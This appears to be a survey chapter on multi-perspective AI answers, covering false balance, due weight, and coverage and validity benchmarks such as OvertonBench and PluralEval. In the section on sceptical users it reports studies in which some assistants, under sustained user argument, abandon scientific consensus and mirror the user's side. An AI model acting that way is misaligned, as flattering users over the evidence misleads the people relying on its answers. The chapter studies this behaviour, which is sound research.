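An answer can describe every group's view accurately and still mislead if some of the reasons it reports are false. Suppose someone asks a model whether their country should introduce a carbon tax, a charge on fuels based on how much carbon dioxide they release. Some opponents say the tax would hurt poorer households. Others say global warming is natural, so the tax would achieve nothing. A model that presents these objections as equally good treats the cause of global warming as an open question, although the science is settled.

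### Taking the question apart

The carbon tax question contains several smaller ones, and a model can sort them by what would settle each. If evidence has settled a part, the model should give the answer. If evidence could settle it but hasn't yet, the model should report the range of findings. If people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about the answer, the dispute is about values, and the model should set out the main views.

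| Part of the question | What could settle it | What the answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Are people causing the warming? | Physical evidence, which has settled it | States that they are |
| Would the tax cut emissions? | Economic evidence, clearer on the direction than on the size | Says that a tax tends to cut them, and gives a range |
| Which households would pay most? | Spending data, once the design of the tax is known | Reports estimates for each design |
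| Who should pay? | No study | Sets out the views |

On the first row, McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, cite research in which 97% of the relevant experts agree that humans contribute to climate change. A multi-perspective answer might then read:

> People are causing the current warming, mainly by burning coal, oil and gas. A carbon tax makes these fuels more expensive, which gives people a reason to burn less. How much less they burn depends on the tax rate and on what they can use instead. People who accept all this still disagree about who should pay. Some would return the money to every household in equal shares, so that poorer families get back more than they pay. Others would use it to cut taxes on work. Some want the companies that sold the fuel to bear the cost, and some oppose any new tax because they think the government already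 takes too much.

Only the second half of this answer presents competing viewpoints, and many real questions should be answered the same way. Sometimes a single word combines a factual question and a value judgment. In "Are vaccines safe?", the word "safe" covers both how often vaccines cause harm, which researchers can count, and how much risk is acceptable.

Popular but mistaken beliefs are harder to classify. Sorensen and colleagues let popular support alone make an answer reasonable, but they introduce the window for questions with "no single established *correct* answer". This implies that popularity can't make an answer reasonable once evidence has settled the question, so the belief that the warming is natural would not qualify even in a country where many voters hold it. The model can still mention these voters. It could write "Some people oppose the tax because they believe the warming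 is natural, which the evidence contradicts", which explains the neighbours' objection without supporting the belief.

### What happened in the newspapers

This problem arose in journalism long before it arose in chatbots. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, searched four leading American newspapers for news stories from 1988 to 2002 that mentioned global warming. They found 3,543 and analysed 636 of them, taking every sixth story in date order. They recorded how each story treated the human contribution to warming and, separately, how it treated decisions about how to respond. They used the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, as their standard for the science.

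Of the 340 stories relevant to the human contribution to global warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the views that people were contributing and that natural changes explained everything. Another 35% presented both views but stressed the human contribution, 6% presented only the human contribution, and the remaining 6% stressed the doubts about it. The balance in coverage differed significantly from the scientific consensus in every year from 1990 onwards. Boykoff and Boykoff blame a professional habit more than political bias. They cite earlier research that describes balance as a substitute for checking claims, which a reporter on a deadline may lack the time or training to do.

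The second measure is more doubtful. According to ScienceBlog, 78% of the articles gave balanced coverage of what to do about warming, with options ranging from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory. Boykoff and Boykoff count this as bias too, because scientists were calling for immediate and mandatory action. Inkstain's blog post *boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that coverage of the science was flawed but objects that the study confuses what the science says with what ought to be done. This is a good objection, because climate scientists can say what will probably happen without a mandatory limit, but whether to impose one also depends on which burdens people should have to bear. Giving both sides of that argument may therefore have been good reporting.

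Newspapers have since improved. McAllister and colleagues examined 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 articles that addressed the causes of climate change, 2,397 (90%) represented them accurately. Another 150 (6%) gave a false balance, and 113 (4%) denied or played down the human role. The sample also included editorials and readers' letters, which the earlier study left out, so the earlier 53% and the later 6% are not exactly comparable. Still, the 2004 figure describes the press a generation ago, and McAllister and colleagues complain that people often cite it as evidence of a current problem.

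### Due weight

Wikipedia's editors handle the same difficulty with a rule about due weight. An article should represent the significant views on its subject in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of how many editors or members of the public hold them. The article on the Earth therefore doesn't weigh the case for a flat Earth.

Taken literally, the rule leaves very little room for dissent on a settled question. If a 200-word answer on the causes of warming divided its space according to the 97% figure, dissenters would get six words. In practice they would get a passing mention or none, which seems right for a general question. Someone who asks what climate sceptics believe should get a full account of those beliefs and the evidence against them.

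Due weight appeals to developers because it needs no opinion poll and doesn't give errors more weight for being popular. But somebody has to decide which sources are reliable. Wikipedia's editors argue about this on public discussion pages, while chatbot users see only the result. The rule also suits the factual parts of the carbon tax question better than the part about who should pay. Economists have published far more on how to design such a tax than people who drive long distances to work have, but those drivers have as much standing to say what is fair.

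### Models and sceptical users

Many chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a model might give false balance when a user doubts the science. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested for this in three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) with questions on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some questions asked about an established fact, such as whether human activity is the main cause of warming since 1950. In others, the user asserted a common myth. Cheon wrote each item in five wordings and varied the user's attitude over four levels (neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical and strongly sceptical). With further variations in framing, the models gave 135,000 responses.

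An automated judge scored false balance from 0 to 3, and the scores stayed near zero whatever the user's attitude, so it was not the main failure. Cheon therefore also measured how often the responses used phrases that assert the scientific consensus. On climate change, Llama's rate rose from 0.066 for the neutral user to 0.185 for the strongly sceptical one. Qwen's rose by 0.054, with a softer tone, and Mistral's hardly changed. When a judge compared pairs of Llama's responses, it rated the response to the sceptic as firmer 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

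Mistral may have stayed steady only because its internal activity barely reflected the user's doubt. Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifiers were right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral.

The models failed in other ways. Llama rebutted climate myths more firmly when the user was sceptical, but it rebutted vaccine myths less firmly. In climate conversations that grew more hostile over five turns, Llama became less firm in stating facts (down 0.38 points from the first turn to the last) and firmer against myths (up 0.50). These conversations covered only a modest number of items, and the models are very small by current standards. Cheon also kept questions involving values out of the main results, so the study provides little evidence about mixed questions like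 the carbon tax, where a two-sided answer is partly appropriate and a model could more easily treat the science as two-sided too.

Some larger models may agree with a sceptic who keeps arguing. This is a worse failure than false balance, which would at least mention the evidence. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás et al., 2026) tested 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, six of them matters of scientific consensus. Another model played the user for five turns, either pressing the assistant for an opinion or arguing for one side without asking. The larger assistants mostly upheld the science when asked for their opinion. Under sustained argument, some of them ended up endorsing whichever side the user took on vaccines, climate change or evolution, though Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 largely held firm. Across all 38 topics, the median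 assistant mirrored the user on 50% when asked for its opinion and on 79% when the user argued.

### Real disputes that models leave out

Models also make the opposite mistake and present a disputed fact as certain. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu collected 1,139 disputed factual claims from Wikidata, the free database that supplies structured facts to Wikipedia. Such claims, for example about which country a contested territory belongs to, can have several legitimate answers depending on which sources and authorities one recognises. None of the four models they tested reliably acknowledged the disputes. Reasoning mode, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, hurt more than it helped.

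A larger test found a similar gap. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, asked 32 models without web access 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. They instructed the models to give every value they could recall and to note the disagreement. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts only 52% of the time, though it nearly always recalled at least one. On questions about government and civic affairs, the models gave both accounts an average of 12% of the time.

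Reasoning raised the share of complete answers by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol but slightly lowered it for the two smallest versions of Qwen3.5. It can help a model find a second account, but it can also lead the model to dismiss one. Asked when Marilyn Monroe died, one of the small Qwen3.5 models gave both reported dates without reasoning. With reasoning, it gave only 5 August 1962 and added that no reputable source reported a different date.

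Mentioning both accounts isn't enough if the reader can't tell how they relate. One question is how many members of New Zealand's parliament voted for a same-sex marriage bill at its first reading. An early report put the number at 78 and a later one at 80, and no model gave both. The tally was corrected, so answering "78 or 80, depending on the source" would wrongly imply that the number is still disputed. Explaining where each figure comes from is more useful, and the marking scheme also gives it full credit. The better answers about Mother Teresa explained that she was born on 26 August and baptised on 27 August.

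### Stating the support for each view

Sorensen and colleagues propose reducing false balance by labeling each answer with its support or certainty. These labels could report two separate quantities, since certainty depends on evidence, while support can also mean the number of people who hold a view. For example, an answer about the carbon tax could describe the evidence for human-caused warming as overwhelming and give the share of adults in a named poll who wanted the revenue returned to households. If it only called a view "widely supported", readers couldn't tell whether that referred to the evidence or to the number of people who held it.

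Models may be unable to supply such labels from memory. Pan and colleagues counted the documents behind each account in a large collection of web text. The more documents backed the less common account, the more often models gave both. Models' recall of a view may therefore depend on how often people have written it down, and so may their estimates of its popularity, but some widely held views seldom appear in print. Models also disagree about the evidence. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by the fact-checking company Lenz, had five leading models judge 1,000 user-submitted claims and found some disagreement among the five on 63% of them. Unanimity is a demanding test, but a label of "settled" would often depend on which chatbot the reader used.

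None of this work compares a model's stated percentages with a survey, so the evidence against such labels is indirect. A model would be safer looking up a poll or a scientific assessment and citing it with its date. It would then have to report its sources faithfully, including where they conflict. *WikiContradict* (2024) gave older models pairs of contradictory passages from Wikipedia, and all the models struggled to reflect the contradiction in their answers. Where no good source exists, it is more honest for a model to write "some people think" than to invent a percentage.

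Even an accurate poll may be a poor guide to how much weight a model should give a moral view, because popularity is weak evidence that the view is right. The democratic case for weighting by popularity is that everyone has to live with a tax law, nobody has special authority over whether it is fair, and readers who want to change it need to know how many people they would have to persuade. Using percentages also keeps a tiny group's opinion from passing for a common one. But in the 1960s, most Americans told pollsters they disapproved of marriage between black and white people. A label reporting this would have been accurate, but a model that also gave the majority more space and better arguments would have made the minority's case harder to judge.

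A model could give similar space to each main view on who should pay the carbon tax, state each view in its strongest form, and report the poll figures separately as facts about public opinion. When it covers whether people cause the warming, it should give each claim space in proportion to the evidence for it.

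## Measuring how many viewpoints an answer covers

The basic way to check whether an answer includes every main view is to measure coverage, the share of the viewpoints in the window that the answer represents. To calculate it, researchers need a list of viewpoints and a test of whether the answer represents each one. Published scores range from below 0.2 to above 0.8, largely because researchers use different lists and tests.

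### How OvertonBench works

Poole-Dayan and colleagues let the people who hold a view decide whether a response represents it. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, is based on a study of 1,208 Americans chosen to reflect the country's mix of age, gender, ethnicity and party. Eight models answered 60 questions. Fifteen are political questions, on subjects such as tariffs and the death penalty, from an earlier study of how much slant people see in chatbots. The other 45 come from PRISM, a collection of questions from people in many countries, and include "Is piracy theft?" and "Should children look after parents in their old age?"

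Each participant received three random questions and wrote a short statement of their own view on each. They then rated how well each of the eight responses represented that view, from 1 ("not at all represented") to 5 ("fully represented"). Finally, they voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

The list of viewpoints comes from the votes. An algorithm adapted from Polis, an online platform for mapping opinion in large groups, puts participants who voted alike into the same group. It compares two people only on the statements they both voted on. It starts a new group when someone's votes are far from those of every existing group, and merges groups that are nearly the same. Each final group counts as one viewpoint, so the researchers don't have to decide in advance how many sides a question has.

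A response covers a viewpoint if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4. For a model *M* and a question *x* with the window *W(x)*,

$$\text{Coverage}(M,x) = \frac{1}{|W(x)|}\sum_{y \in W(x)} \mathbf{1}\{y \in M(x)\},$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the response covers viewpoint *y* and 0 if it doesn't. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over *n* questions:

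$$\text{OvertonScore}(M) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Coverage}(M,x_i).$$

This score treats a view held by three people like a view held by forty. A weighted variant counts each viewpoint in proportion to its share of the participants, *p_y*, before averaging over the questions:

$$\text{Coverage}_w(M,x) = \sum_{y \in W(x)} p_y\,\mathbf{1}\{y \in M(x)\}.$$

The question on gun control shows how unweighted and weighted coverage differ. The question had six viewpoints, and the response from o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, covered two of them. One, held by about 61% of participants, was that stricter laws are needed to reduce violence. The other, held by about 5%, accepted some regulation but affirmed the constitutional right to own guns. The unweighted coverage is 2/6, or 0.33, and the weighted coverage is about 0.61 + 0.05 = 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the six.

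Two models can also have the same unweighted coverage but very different weighted coverage. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick each covered four of eight viewpoints. The four Claude covered belonged to 7% of the participants, while the four Llama covered belonged to 86%.

### What the models scored

The table gives OvertonScores for all 60 questions and for each set separately. Poole-Dayan and colleagues statistically adjusted the scores for question difficulty.

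| Model | All 60 questions | 15 political questions | 45 PRISM questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
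| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

On average, a response satisfactorily covered about two in five viewpoints, for a mean score of 0.39. Covering exactly one viewpoint on every question would score 0.17. When the researchers counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models' responses covered it, the score rose only to 0.69. On average, nearly a third of the viewpoints on a question were not satisfactorily covered by any model.

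The mean weighted score is 0.48, lower than the 0.52 that responses would score if they satisfied only the largest group on each question. Only DeepSeek V3 scored above 0.52, at 0.53. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that members of a large group may disagree about whether a response represents them, which makes it harder to reach an average of 4.

The overall ranking is a poor guide to choosing a model. Across all 60 questions, only Gemma's unweighted score differed significantly from the average. DeepSeek V3 rose from last on the political questions to first on the PRISM questions, while o4-mini fell from first to seventh. Every model scored higher on the PRISM questions, perhaps partly because those questions produced fewer viewpoints, 7.1 on average compared with 9.6.

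### How far to trust the groups

Since 1,208 people answered three questions each, every question had about 60 participants. The 5% who held the mixed view on guns were therefore about three people. On diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered one of the four viewpoints, for a coverage of 0.25, but its weighted coverage of 0.017 corresponds to a single participant. A question about firing government workers split its participants into 19 groups. When a group has only one member, that person ticking 4 instead of 3 can change whether a response counts as covering the viewpoint.

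The groups reflect real differences. Participants approved 85% of the statements they saw from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. The 49% approval rate also shows how much neighbouring viewpoints overlap, so a slightly different algorithm might have drawn the boundaries elsewhere and changed the denominator of the coverage score.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues define a viewpoint as covered when a majority of its holders feel represented, but they calculate coverage by checking whether the holders' average rating reaches a cut-off. If six people in a group of ten rate a response 5 and the other four rate it 1, most of the group feels fully represented, but the average is only 3.4, so the viewpoint counts as not covered. When the researchers tried cut-offs between 3.6 and 4, the three highest-ranked models stayed the same, but the order of the others changed somewhat.

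More seriously, the rating may be unfair to multi-perspective answers. Someone who wants stricter gun laws might read a response with one paragraph for each of six views, where one paragraph states their view well and the other five state views they reject. They could reasonably say that the response represents them only partly, and choose 3. If everyone did the same, a response containing every viewpoint would have a coverage of zero.

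In an example from Poole-Dayan and colleagues on carbon emissions, 49 people want strict rules, 3 want regulation balanced against its economic effects, and 8 want companies left alone. The o4-mini response argued that long-term gains outweigh the cost of strict rules, and it satisfied the 49. Llama 4 Maverick recommended "a balanced approach" and satisfied only the 3. Each response covered one of the three viewpoints, but coverage weighted by group size was 0.82 for o4-mini and 0.05 for Llama 4 Maverick. The example supports the earlier point that a vague centrist answer represents centrists, and also shows that a response can earn most of the weighted score by arguing for the majority.

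Asking participants whether a response "includes a fair statement of your view" might separate inclusion from agreement, but OvertonBench has no such rating.

### Replacing the raters with a model

Recruiting a thousand people for every new model is slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, predict the ratings. For each prediction, the model was given the participant's written view and their ratings of the other seven responses to the same question. In a test on the 15 political questions, its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Using the mean of the participant's other seven ratings as the prediction gave an error of 0.70, so reading the response being rated added little.

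The benchmark's main purpose is to rank models, and the reported result for ranking is much better. The researchers replaced the human ratings of one model at a time with predictions, recalculated the scores, and compared the new ranking with the original. The rank correlation averaged 0.88, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

This test is easier than it sounds, because every comparison uses human ratings for seven of the eight models. The published scores allow a harder test that ranks all eight models by predictions alone. The rank correlation with the human ranking is then only about 0.26. It is low mostly because of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 0.23 with people and 0.33 with the judge, enough to move it from seventh place to first. Without Claude, the correlation is about 0.68.

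The judge can still help a developer discard weak versions of a model before a human study, as the researchers propose. Three of the four models it ranks highest are also in the people's top four. It can't score answers to a new question without new participants, because it relies on their ratings of other responses.

In an appendix, the judge scores three later models on the political questions. Grok 4 gets 0.35, GPT-5.1 gets 0.33, and Gemini 3 Pro gets 0.19, the lowest of all eleven models. The highest score is still o4-mini's 0.36, but the judge was off by 0.10 for Claude, so the 0.01 gap between o4-mini and Grok 4 is too small to rank them. Gemini 3 Pro's score is low enough to suggest that newer models don't automatically cover more viewpoints, though only a human study could confirm this. The companies have since released newer models.

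### Coverage and neutrality

Models that cover more viewpoints may be perceived as less neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with slant scores from the earlier study, in which people judged which of two responses leaned more to one side. Models with higher coverage tended to have a stronger perceived slant towards the Democrats, so coverage and perceived neutrality were negatively correlated (-0.41).

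That number comes from seven models and the 15 questions the two studies share. With seven data points, a conventional 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.89 to +0.50, which includes a fairly strong relationship in the opposite direction. o4-mini also has a large influence on the result because it had by far the highest coverage on these questions and was the second most slanted model in the earlier study.

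Even a firm correlation between coverage and perceived slant would have several explanations. Readers might find a response slanted because it includes a view they dislike, which would mean that covering more views makes a response seem less fair. But a response that argues for strict carbon rules would also look slanted to many readers, and it would gain coverage by satisfying a large group. In that case, the correlation would only show that one-sided responses please people on that side. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to add viewpoints to a response and see how both ratings change.

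### What company tests measure

AI companies mostly test whether their models treat two political sides alike. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might ask for the case for rent control and the other for the case against it. A language model then grades whether the two responses have the same depth, engagement and quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

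A model can pass this test without writing a multi-perspective answer. If it writes equally excellent essays for and against rent control, the pair is even-handed, but each reader sees only one side. Anthropic therefore also recorded how often a response acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so 46% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 only 28%. Many of the prompts ask for one side, so a low figure may mean only that the model followed the request. Each pair also covers only two sides, so the test wouldn't detect that a model never mentions a third option, such as rent subsidies.

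OpenAI's October 2025 test comes a little closer to measuring coverage. It has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from neutral to politically charged on either side. A model scores each response for five faults. One is "asymmetric coverage", which means emphasising one perspective where several are legitimate. Others include stating a political opinion as the tested model's own and dismissing the user's opinion. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models had about 30% less bias on this test than the models before them. It also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but that total includes responses to non-political requests, such as those for recipes and code.

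Both companies have since released newer models, and neither percentage can be compared with an OvertonScore. These tests help catch a model that writes three paragraphs for one party and a cursory sentence for the other. Checking whether an answer leaves out a group altogether still requires a list of views.

### Checking answers against a written list

Several measures replace the panel of participants with a written list. The oldest approach uses an entailment model, which predicts whether one piece of text implies another. For example, "Closing the site would silence people who did nothing wrong" implies that free speech is at stake. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) took 3,132 situations, such as taking down the online forum 4chan, each with a list of relevant values. It then used an entailment model to count how many of the listed values each response reflected.

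The method is practical to run on thousands of responses and gives the same result every time. But a language model generated the list of values and people then checked its entries, so a value missing from the list can never count as missing from a response. The entailment score also doesn't measure whether people who care about free speech would think the response took it seriously, and one perfunctory sentence may be enough to count as covering it.

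*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) takes its list of viewpoints from public arguments instead. Its framework, PluralEval, uses about 1,200 Reddit threads, including some on economics, politics and personal disputes. A program splits the comments into single opinions and groups those that make the same point. A language model then judges which groups of opinions a response expresses. The main finding is that models cover fewer viewpoints once the user reveals a belief, because they leave out opposing views. Someone who tells a model that they support rent control may therefore get a less complete answer than someone who only asks about it.

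In discussion with the paper's reviewers, Mundada and colleagues reported that the judge agreed with people on 80% of 100 test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. In most of its errors, the judge accepted an opinion on the same topic that made a subtly different point, which inflates coverage. The researchers replied that this happens for every model, which keeps comparisons between models valid but doesn't correct the scores themselves. One reviewer objected that an experiment counted the views covered across several responses to the same question, whereas users normally see one. Another pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and the researchers agreed to describe their results as specific to Reddit.

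A low score is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes a measure by Majer and colleagues that compares a model's book reviews with an equally large sample of reviews by people whose writing wasn't used to make the list of perspectives. If twenty reviewers together mention 60% of the perspectives on a novel, a model that mentions 55% in twenty reviews is doing nearly as well. OvertonBench has no such human comparison, so nobody knows what an experienced journalist would score on the gun control question.

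### Measuring coverage by surprise

*DEBATEQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage without deciding whether each view is present or absent. The researchers collected 2,941 debatable questions, such as whether birth order influences personality. For each question, they retrieved three to five documents from kinds of websites they considered trustworthy, including university and government sites. GPT-4 extracted the points of view and wrote an explanation of each one. Three annotators checked these "partial answers", and the researchers removed 767 of them.

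To score a response *A*, a small language model reads it and is then tested on how well it can predict the words of each partial answer *PA*. The measure of prediction is perplexity, which is low when the text is unsurprising. For a partial answer with the words or word pieces *y₁* to *y_N*, it is

$$\text{PPL}(PA \mid A) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(y_i \mid A, y_1,\ldots,y_{i-1})\right).$$

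Adding this up over all the partial answers gives the Perspective Diversity score, where lower is better. If the response explains a view well, much of the matching partial answer's content is already in the small model's input, which makes that partial answer easier to predict. The rank correlation between this score and people's rankings of responses was about 0.83, higher than the correlation for GPT-4o's ratings.

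The twelve models tested all date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o had the best score, 3.07 (lower is better), and the tiny Qwen2 0.5B had the worst, 6.56. GPT-4o's answers averaged 434 tokens (words or word pieces), compared with 72 for Qwen2 0.5B. Ranking the models by answer length gives almost the same order as ranking them by score, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Longer answers have room for more views, so the link between length and score may be partly legitimate. But we can't tell from the study how much of GPT-4o's lead comes from choosing better views and how much from writing more.

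Xu and colleagues also measured whether a response acknowledges that there is a dispute, which was much easier for the models than covering many viewpoints. One of the two judging models found an acknowledgement in 95% of GPT-4o's answers and in 79% of those from the smallest Qwen model. Saying "this is a controversial topic" takes one sentence, and a model can learn to say it about nearly anything. Xu and colleagues warn that either score could reward false balance, for instance if a model listed many views on climate change as though they were equally sound.

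### Can models count opinions?

Most of these measures depend on a language model recognising when two passages express the same view. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested that skill directly in *PERSPECTRA*. They took 762 arguments for and against 100 controversial claims from Kialo, a site for structured debates, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in five ways in the style of Reddit comments. The benchmark tests how well a model reads opinions, so a high score doesn't mean the model's own answers cover many of them.

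In one task, the models read a paragraph that mixed several rewritten arguments and counted the distinct opinions. The most accurate model, QwQ-32B, got the number right 36% of the time, compared with 44% for people. On 47 paragraphs that all twelve models got wrong, 72% of the errors were overcounts, often because a model counted two wordings of one opinion as two opinions. In one case, four of eight passages contained the same complaint, that schools harm students' mental health by enforcing conformity.

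Matching a rewritten argument to its original was easier. The best model was right 85% of the time and people 91%. Models rarely matched an argument to one from the opposing side, but they did mix up similar arguments on the same side. For example, if the argument was that trophy hunting pays for conservation and also helps local people, a model might choose the wrong one as the main point. The third task was to judge which side a mixed paragraph favoured. GPT-4o was the best model at 76%, compared with 86% for people. Many of the hardest paragraphs contained arguments in which a point is conceded and then rejected.

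Nie and colleagues tested models that are now well behind the best, and newer ones may count opinions better. The human result is the more lasting problem, because if people agree with the answer key on the number of opinions less than half the time, that number is partly a convention. The same response will usually get a lower coverage score on a benchmark that divides a debate into ten views than on one that divides it into four.

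### How the definition changes the score

Coverage scores can depend heavily on the definition used. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases in which a doctor could reasonably recommend either of two options. They adapted the OvertonScore to the models' explanations and found a mean coverage of 0.86, more than twice the mean on OvertonBench.

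The "viewpoints" here are four values from medical ethics: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), acting in their interest (beneficence), avoiding harm (nonmaleficence) and treating people fairly (justice). In one case, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. Beneficence and nonmaleficence favour holding the patient, while autonomy and justice favour letting them go. A response covers a value if at least one sentence discusses it, apart from sentences that only repeat the facts of the case. The score is the average of the coverage on each side:

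$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{values mentioned for option 1}}{\text{values favouring option 1}} + \frac{\text{values mentioned for option 2}}{\text{values favouring option 2}}\right).$$

A response that discusses the patient's safety, the benefit of treatment and the patient's wishes, but not fairness, scores ½(2/2 + 1/2) = 0.75. The response gets credit for the patient's wishes if a classifier finds a sentence about them, even if the next sentence overrides them. The score doesn't depend on whether people who oppose involuntary treatment would feel represented. A model has at most four broad values to mention, and doctors routinely discuss all of them.

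Chandak and colleagues calculated a second score, "emphasis", from the share of a response that discusses each value. It was lower, at 0.61. They suggest that models may write more about the values behind their own recommendation. When the researchers asked each model about each case ten times, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82% of the cases. Yet in 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of a panel of 25 doctors chose the same option. Someone who saw only the coverage score might conclude that the models leave the choice open, but they nearly always argue for one option.

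The figures of 0.86 and 0.39 are therefore compatible. Models are good at mentioning the main considerations on each side but much worse at satisfying the people who care about them. A company could truthfully report either number as its model's "coverage", so readers need the definition to interpret it.

### Why coverage needs validity

Coverage has a loophole, which is that a model can raise its score by listing every view it can think of. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair it with validity, the share of the viewpoints in the response that people actually hold or find defensible. If *O_H* is the set of views with human support and *O_M* is the set of views in the model's response, then

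$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_H|}, \qquad \text{Validity} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_M|}.$$

Suppose again that the rent control question has four viewpoints. One response gives three of them and nothing else, so its coverage is 0.75 and its validity is 1. Another gives all four along with six views that nobody in the city holds and no evidence supports, so its coverage is 1 and its validity is 0.4. Coverage alone ranks the second response higher, although a reader would have to find the four real views among ten and might take the other six seriously.

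The original definition of Overton pluralism already rules this out, since it requires coverage and validity to both be 1. OvertonBench tests only the first half, since its participants rate how well a response represents their own view and no one checks for views that belong to no group. PluralEval measures both, under the names recall and precision, which come from research on search engines. The two are often combined in a single number called F1, which is high only when both are high:

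$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{coverage} \times \text{validity}}{\text{coverage} + \text{validity}}.$$

The shorter rent control response gets 0.86 and the longer one 0.57, which is the order most readers would probably choose.

Repetition can distort both measures. If a response argues for tenants' security in three different wordings, a careless count would find three valid views. Language models often write such duplicates. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) checked 31,028 situations with machine-written perspectives and found at least one redundant perspective in 16,123 of them. In some, the same complaint about property rights appeared twice, once as a legal matter and once as a moral one.

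Validity is also harder to measure than coverage, because a list of views is never complete. If 1% of the population holds a view, a random sample of 60 people will miss it more than half the time. A model that mentions this view would then lose points for giving a more complete answer than the sample did. A view can also be defensible on the evidence without having any supporters in a Reddit thread. Researchers should therefore show an unmatched view to more people, and ask whether they hold it or find it defensible, before counting it as invalid.

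## Producing several viewpoints by prompting and by combining models

A developer can change which viewpoints a model presents without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The easiest way is to write better instructions. Other methods combine the outputs of several models, or control which documents the model reads before it answers. A company that rents access to a model and cannot retrain it can still use most of these methods.

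### Writing the instruction

The simplest prompt asks the model for a variety of views. *Modular Pluralism* tested the instruction "Make sure your response reflects diverse values and perspectives" as a baseline for its more elaborate system. This instruction did not reliably widen the range of values in the responses, which often followed a rigid pattern of "on one hand", "on the other" and "therefore", with room for only two views and a conclusion. The models tested included Llama 2 and ChatGPT as it was in 2024, and current models may follow the instruction better.

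A fixed template gives the developer more control. Stray and colleagues made their balanced responses in two stages. GPT-5.4 first wrote a 150-word case for each side, stating the arguments directly instead of attributing them to "supporters". A second prompt contained both cases and asked for four paragraphs. The first paragraph addresses the user's question and acknowledges that people disagree, the next two give shortened versions of the two cases at equal length, and the last describes the trade-offs without taking a side. They put the "for" case first on exactly half of the questions, and regenerated any response that exceeded 150 words or gave the two sides different numbers of lines.

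Participants on both sides approved of these responses at similar rates. But the template fixes the number of sides before the model starts writing. It also cuts each side's 150-word case by more than half, because both cases, an opening and a closing have to fit into 150 words.

Another approach is to ask for the criteria behind each view before the view itself. A criterion is a word or short phrase, such as "privacy" or "teamwork", naming what matters to the person who holds the view. Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?*, gave models a statement and asked for as many opinions as possible from different people, each with a stance, its criteria and an explanation. The prompt included one worked example with ten opinions. They measured variety as the average distance in meaning between the explanations, where 0 means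 identical.

On statements about social norms, asking for criteria raised the variety of Mixtral's opinions from 0.27 to 0.32 but barely changed that of GPT-4, the strongest model tested (0.388 to 0.392). Without the worked example, criteria made GPT-4's opinions less varied (0.29 compared with 0.32). Five worked examples also produced less variety than one, because the models copied them too closely. Criteria may therefore add little variety to a current model's answers, but they still help a developer see when two seemingly different views rest on the same concern.

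A prompt for the rent control question could combine these ideas:

> Should our city adopt rent control? First list the considerations that lead people to different answers. For each one, name a group that raises it and the policy that group prefers. Merge entries that support the same policy for the same reason. Then state any facts the evidence has settled. Write one short paragraph for each remaining view, giving its best reason, and keep the paragraphs similar in length. Don't recommend a policy.

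The list might look like this:

| Consideration | Who raises it | Policy they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Families can stay near work and school | Tenants' groups | Limit rents |
| Owners keep building and repairing | Builders and landlords | No limit |
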